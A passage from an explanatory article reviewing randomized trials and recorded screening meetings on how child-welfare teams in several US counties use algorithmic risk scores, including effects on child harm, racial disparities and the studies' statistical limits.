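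They then counted particular words. With the score available, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose by 4 percentage points from 59 percent. The share with words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", rose by 4 points from 65 percent. Both changes are borderline statistically significant. The increase in time words is also ambiguous, because teams may have been commenting on the score, for example by writing that it was high because of "prior" reports, and not thinking harder about the family.

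Stronger support comes from the cases in which the score helped. Almost all the fall in harm was in reports where the notes showed uncertainty, the discussion lasted 15 minutes or more, or the child had recently been to hospital for a related reason. Seeing the score made no difference in simple cases. This fits the idea that a summary of the history is most useful when there is a lot to think about, but the same pattern would appear if complicated cases just had more harm to prevent.

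The trial can't show whether the number itself mattered, because any score, high or low, might have reminded the team to take the family's history seriously. A trial in which some teams saw a plain summary of the records with no score would help settle this.

### If the score had decided

The county could not lawfully let the score choose whom to investigate, so Grimon and Mills estimated the result from the group in which teams had no score. They imagined a rule that investigates the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, the same number that the teams chose. Because teams investigated about 30 percent of children at every score, the rule and the teams would agree only about as often as chance would produce. For 100 children, the overlap would be roughly as follows:

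| | Rule investigates | Rule closes |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | 9 | 21 |
| **Team closed** | 21 | 49 |

Hospital records show what happened to the 58 children on whom the rule and the team agree. For the other 42, Grimon and Mills had to make assumptions. They assumed that the 21 children whom only the team investigated would have been no worse off without a visit, which favors the rule. For the 21 whom only the rule would investigate, they tried a range of possible benefits from a visit.

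Even with this advantage, the rule did not beat teams that had the score. The teams did slightly better under any realistic assumption about how much a visit helps, but the difference could easily be chance. The evidence on harm to children shows no advantage for automation, but it doesn't establish the claim in Grimon and Mills's abstract that people and the tool together "would outperform algorithmic automation." The evidence is firmer that the rule would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than the teams did on their own.

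Their other estimate concerns a mandatory cut-off, which would remove teams' discretion only for the highest scores. Among children with a score of 20 whose reports the teams closed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team did not see the score, and only about 0.1 above when it did. Without the score, the team was missing some children in serious danger whom a mandatory rule would have caught. With it, teams seem to have found most of those children themselves, so a mandatory rule would mainly have added investigations of other children. The difference between the groups has a p-value of 0.07 and concerns only one score out of twenty, so it is weak evidence for or against a default like Allegheny's.

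### Only 170 Black children

Black children made up about 4 percent of the sample. Among children with below-median scores, teams that did not see the score investigated Black children about 43 percentage points more often than other children, according to the paper's regression table (the text gives 60 points). When teams saw the score, the gap almost disappeared.

This result would be important if it held up, but the samples are very small. When Grimon and Mills split the Black children by score and by group, the smallest set had only 23 children. Reports in the trial listed 2.2 children on average, and a team makes one decision for the whole household, so 23 children may represent only about ten decisions. The estimated effect falls by about half and is no longer significant when Grimon and Mills use hospital records to help identify race, or when they use the method they registered in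 advance. Race was missing for 29 percent of children.

The results on harm are weaker still. Grimon and Mills estimate that the score cut the gap in harm between each of four groups (Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children) and other children by 55 to 82 percent. None of the four reductions is statistically significant, and for Black children the probability of a change that large by chance is 0.55. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result for the four groups, but it came from a software error that Grimon and Mills have since corrected.

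### Listening to the meetings

In a January 2026 article in *Sociological Science*, a team led by the sociologist Martin Eiermann, which included Wildeman, studied conversations instead of notes. Douglas County, south of Denver, videotaped 52 screening meetings soon after it introduced a risk score. The 41 usable recordings covered 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see the score. Those teams first discussed the report and formed a view, then opened the score and were supposed to factor it into the final decision.

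Discussions averaged about 12 minutes. When the score matched the team's view, members noted this with some satisfaction and moved on without questioning the score.

Teams mostly disregarded scores in the middle of the range. One team was still undecided after a difficult discussion, then got a score of 8, which didn't help. A worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, but the teams never discussed it, so they had no way to tell whether a 12 was a reason to act.

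Teams gave more attention to very high and very low scores, but they usually explained away scores that surprised them. Their most common explanation was that the score relied on old records. Workers expected a family with many past reports to score high however minor the new allegation was, and a family with no record to score low even if a child had just been hurt. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns about the parents were in the past and the agency had already looked into them. Workers also suspected that the tool weighted alcohol too heavily, or pointed to information it didn't have, such as which parent the child was living with.

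Some of these explanations were sound, since the tool did leave out the new allegation, but others were guesses. Workers had three hours of training, but some admitted that they hadn't read the materials or didn't know which records the score used. They often assumed, wrongly, that it counted parents' criminal records.

The researchers found only two reports in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had decided to close an unclear report of physical abuse. After seeing a score of 16, one member argued for taking the child's cuts more seriously. The other involved alleged sexual abuse of a child who already had an open report. The team had meant to leave the new report closed, but after seeing a score of 20 it asked the colleagues handling the open report to look into both reports.

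The figure of two out of 207 slightly understates the scores' influence, because only some of the teams could see a score. The researchers also found no overall association between scores and decisions, but with so few reports, the test could have missed a real one. Its margin of error allows for the chance of investigation rising from 30 percent at the lowest score to more than 50 percent at the highest.

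Wildeman's team found that workers opened the score as instructed, made a game of guessing it, and didn't treat it as a threat to their profession. The team found no principled resistance, whereas many of the judges in Pennsylvania objected to risk scores as such. The workers knew that researchers were watching, and the recordings come from the tool's first months, so habits may have changed since.

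### The trial behind the recordings

The recordings came from a randomized trial that Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Wildeman ran in Douglas County and published in 2025. According to Wildeman's later article, teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports but treated low-risk reports no differently. The researchers suggest that workers fear missing a child in danger more than a needless investigation. Grimon and Mills add that the trial found the score slightly shortened discussions.

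That trial can't show whether the score made children safer. Teams had the score on some days and not others, so a family could be reported once without a score and later with one. Most reports in such counties concern families that have been reported before, so the two groups would have become more alike over time. The pandemic also disrupted the trial. Grimon and Mills's design was better suited to measuring effects on children because it fixed each household's group from the start.

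### Can a score matter without being followed?

The two accounts agree that, in both counties, teams with a score investigated high-scoring families about as often as teams without one. They disagree about whether seeing the score had any effect, but their numbers on this question are closer than the headlines suggest.

Suppose a team in Grimon and Mills's county handles 100 children and investigates 30. At the rates in their study, investigators would find injuries on about 1.8 of the 30 without the score and 3.3 with it. A team could produce that difference by investigating one or two injured children it would otherwise have screened out, and closing one or two other cases to keep the total the same. In Douglas County, if about half of the 207 reports had a score, the two changed decisions also amount to about 2 in 100. A change that small would be very hard to detect in transcripts, but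 it could matter a great deal to the children concerned. The PSA likewise changed which defendants Dane County's judge released but not how many.

The timing of the score may also matter. Douglas County's teams opened it after they had reached a view, when the easiest response to a surprising score was to find fault with the tool. In Grimon and Mills's county, someone read out the score after the account of the call and before the main discussion. Hearing the score then can affect what people look up and ask about, without anyone having to admit to changing a decision. Nobody has tested this explanation, although a county could easily do so by varying when its teams see the score.

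A score can therefore influence decisions even when people don't follow it, at least in principle. It has to contain information they would otherwise overlook, and they need other information good enough to know when the score is misleading. Screening teams had the new allegation, which the tool did not use. That may be why their departures from the score did much less damage than those of the mid-Atlantic bail judges, most of whom predicted worse than the tool they overrode. But most of the evidence for this kind of influence comes from one trial with several borderline results, in a county where 92 percent of residents are white.

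### Two other counties

Following scores more closely has sometimes helped. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial in Northampton County with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors used the score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to it increased foster-care placements and services for the children with the highest scores and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no sign that racial disparities widened. These supervisors make their decisions at a different point in the process than hotline teams do, which may explain why they could act on the score more directly.

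In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied screening teams in a large, unnamed western county. Vaithianathan leads the group that built the Colorado scores. From December 2021, a technical limit let only teams meeting in the morning see the score. Teams with access investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent more of them to a less intrusive kind of assessment, but they didn't investigate more high-risk reports.

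The comparison is weak, because morning teams investigated 48 percent of cases and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average score was the same. The researchers couldn't check whether the teams' rates had always differed, because unreliable time stamps made it impossible to sort earlier meetings into morning and afternoon.

Their most interesting finding is that the effects faded while teams opened the score more often. A county that tracks only how often staff look at a score may therefore miss a decline in its effect. Grimon and Mills saw no such decline over the first three-quarters of their trial, but the whole trial lasted only 17 months.

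Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies consider investigating high-risk reports unless the team gives a reason not to. Such a rule would probably make the score's influence last longer, as Allegheny's high-risk default seems to have done. It could also lead to more investigations of little use, as Grimon and Mills's estimate of a mandatory cut-off suggests.
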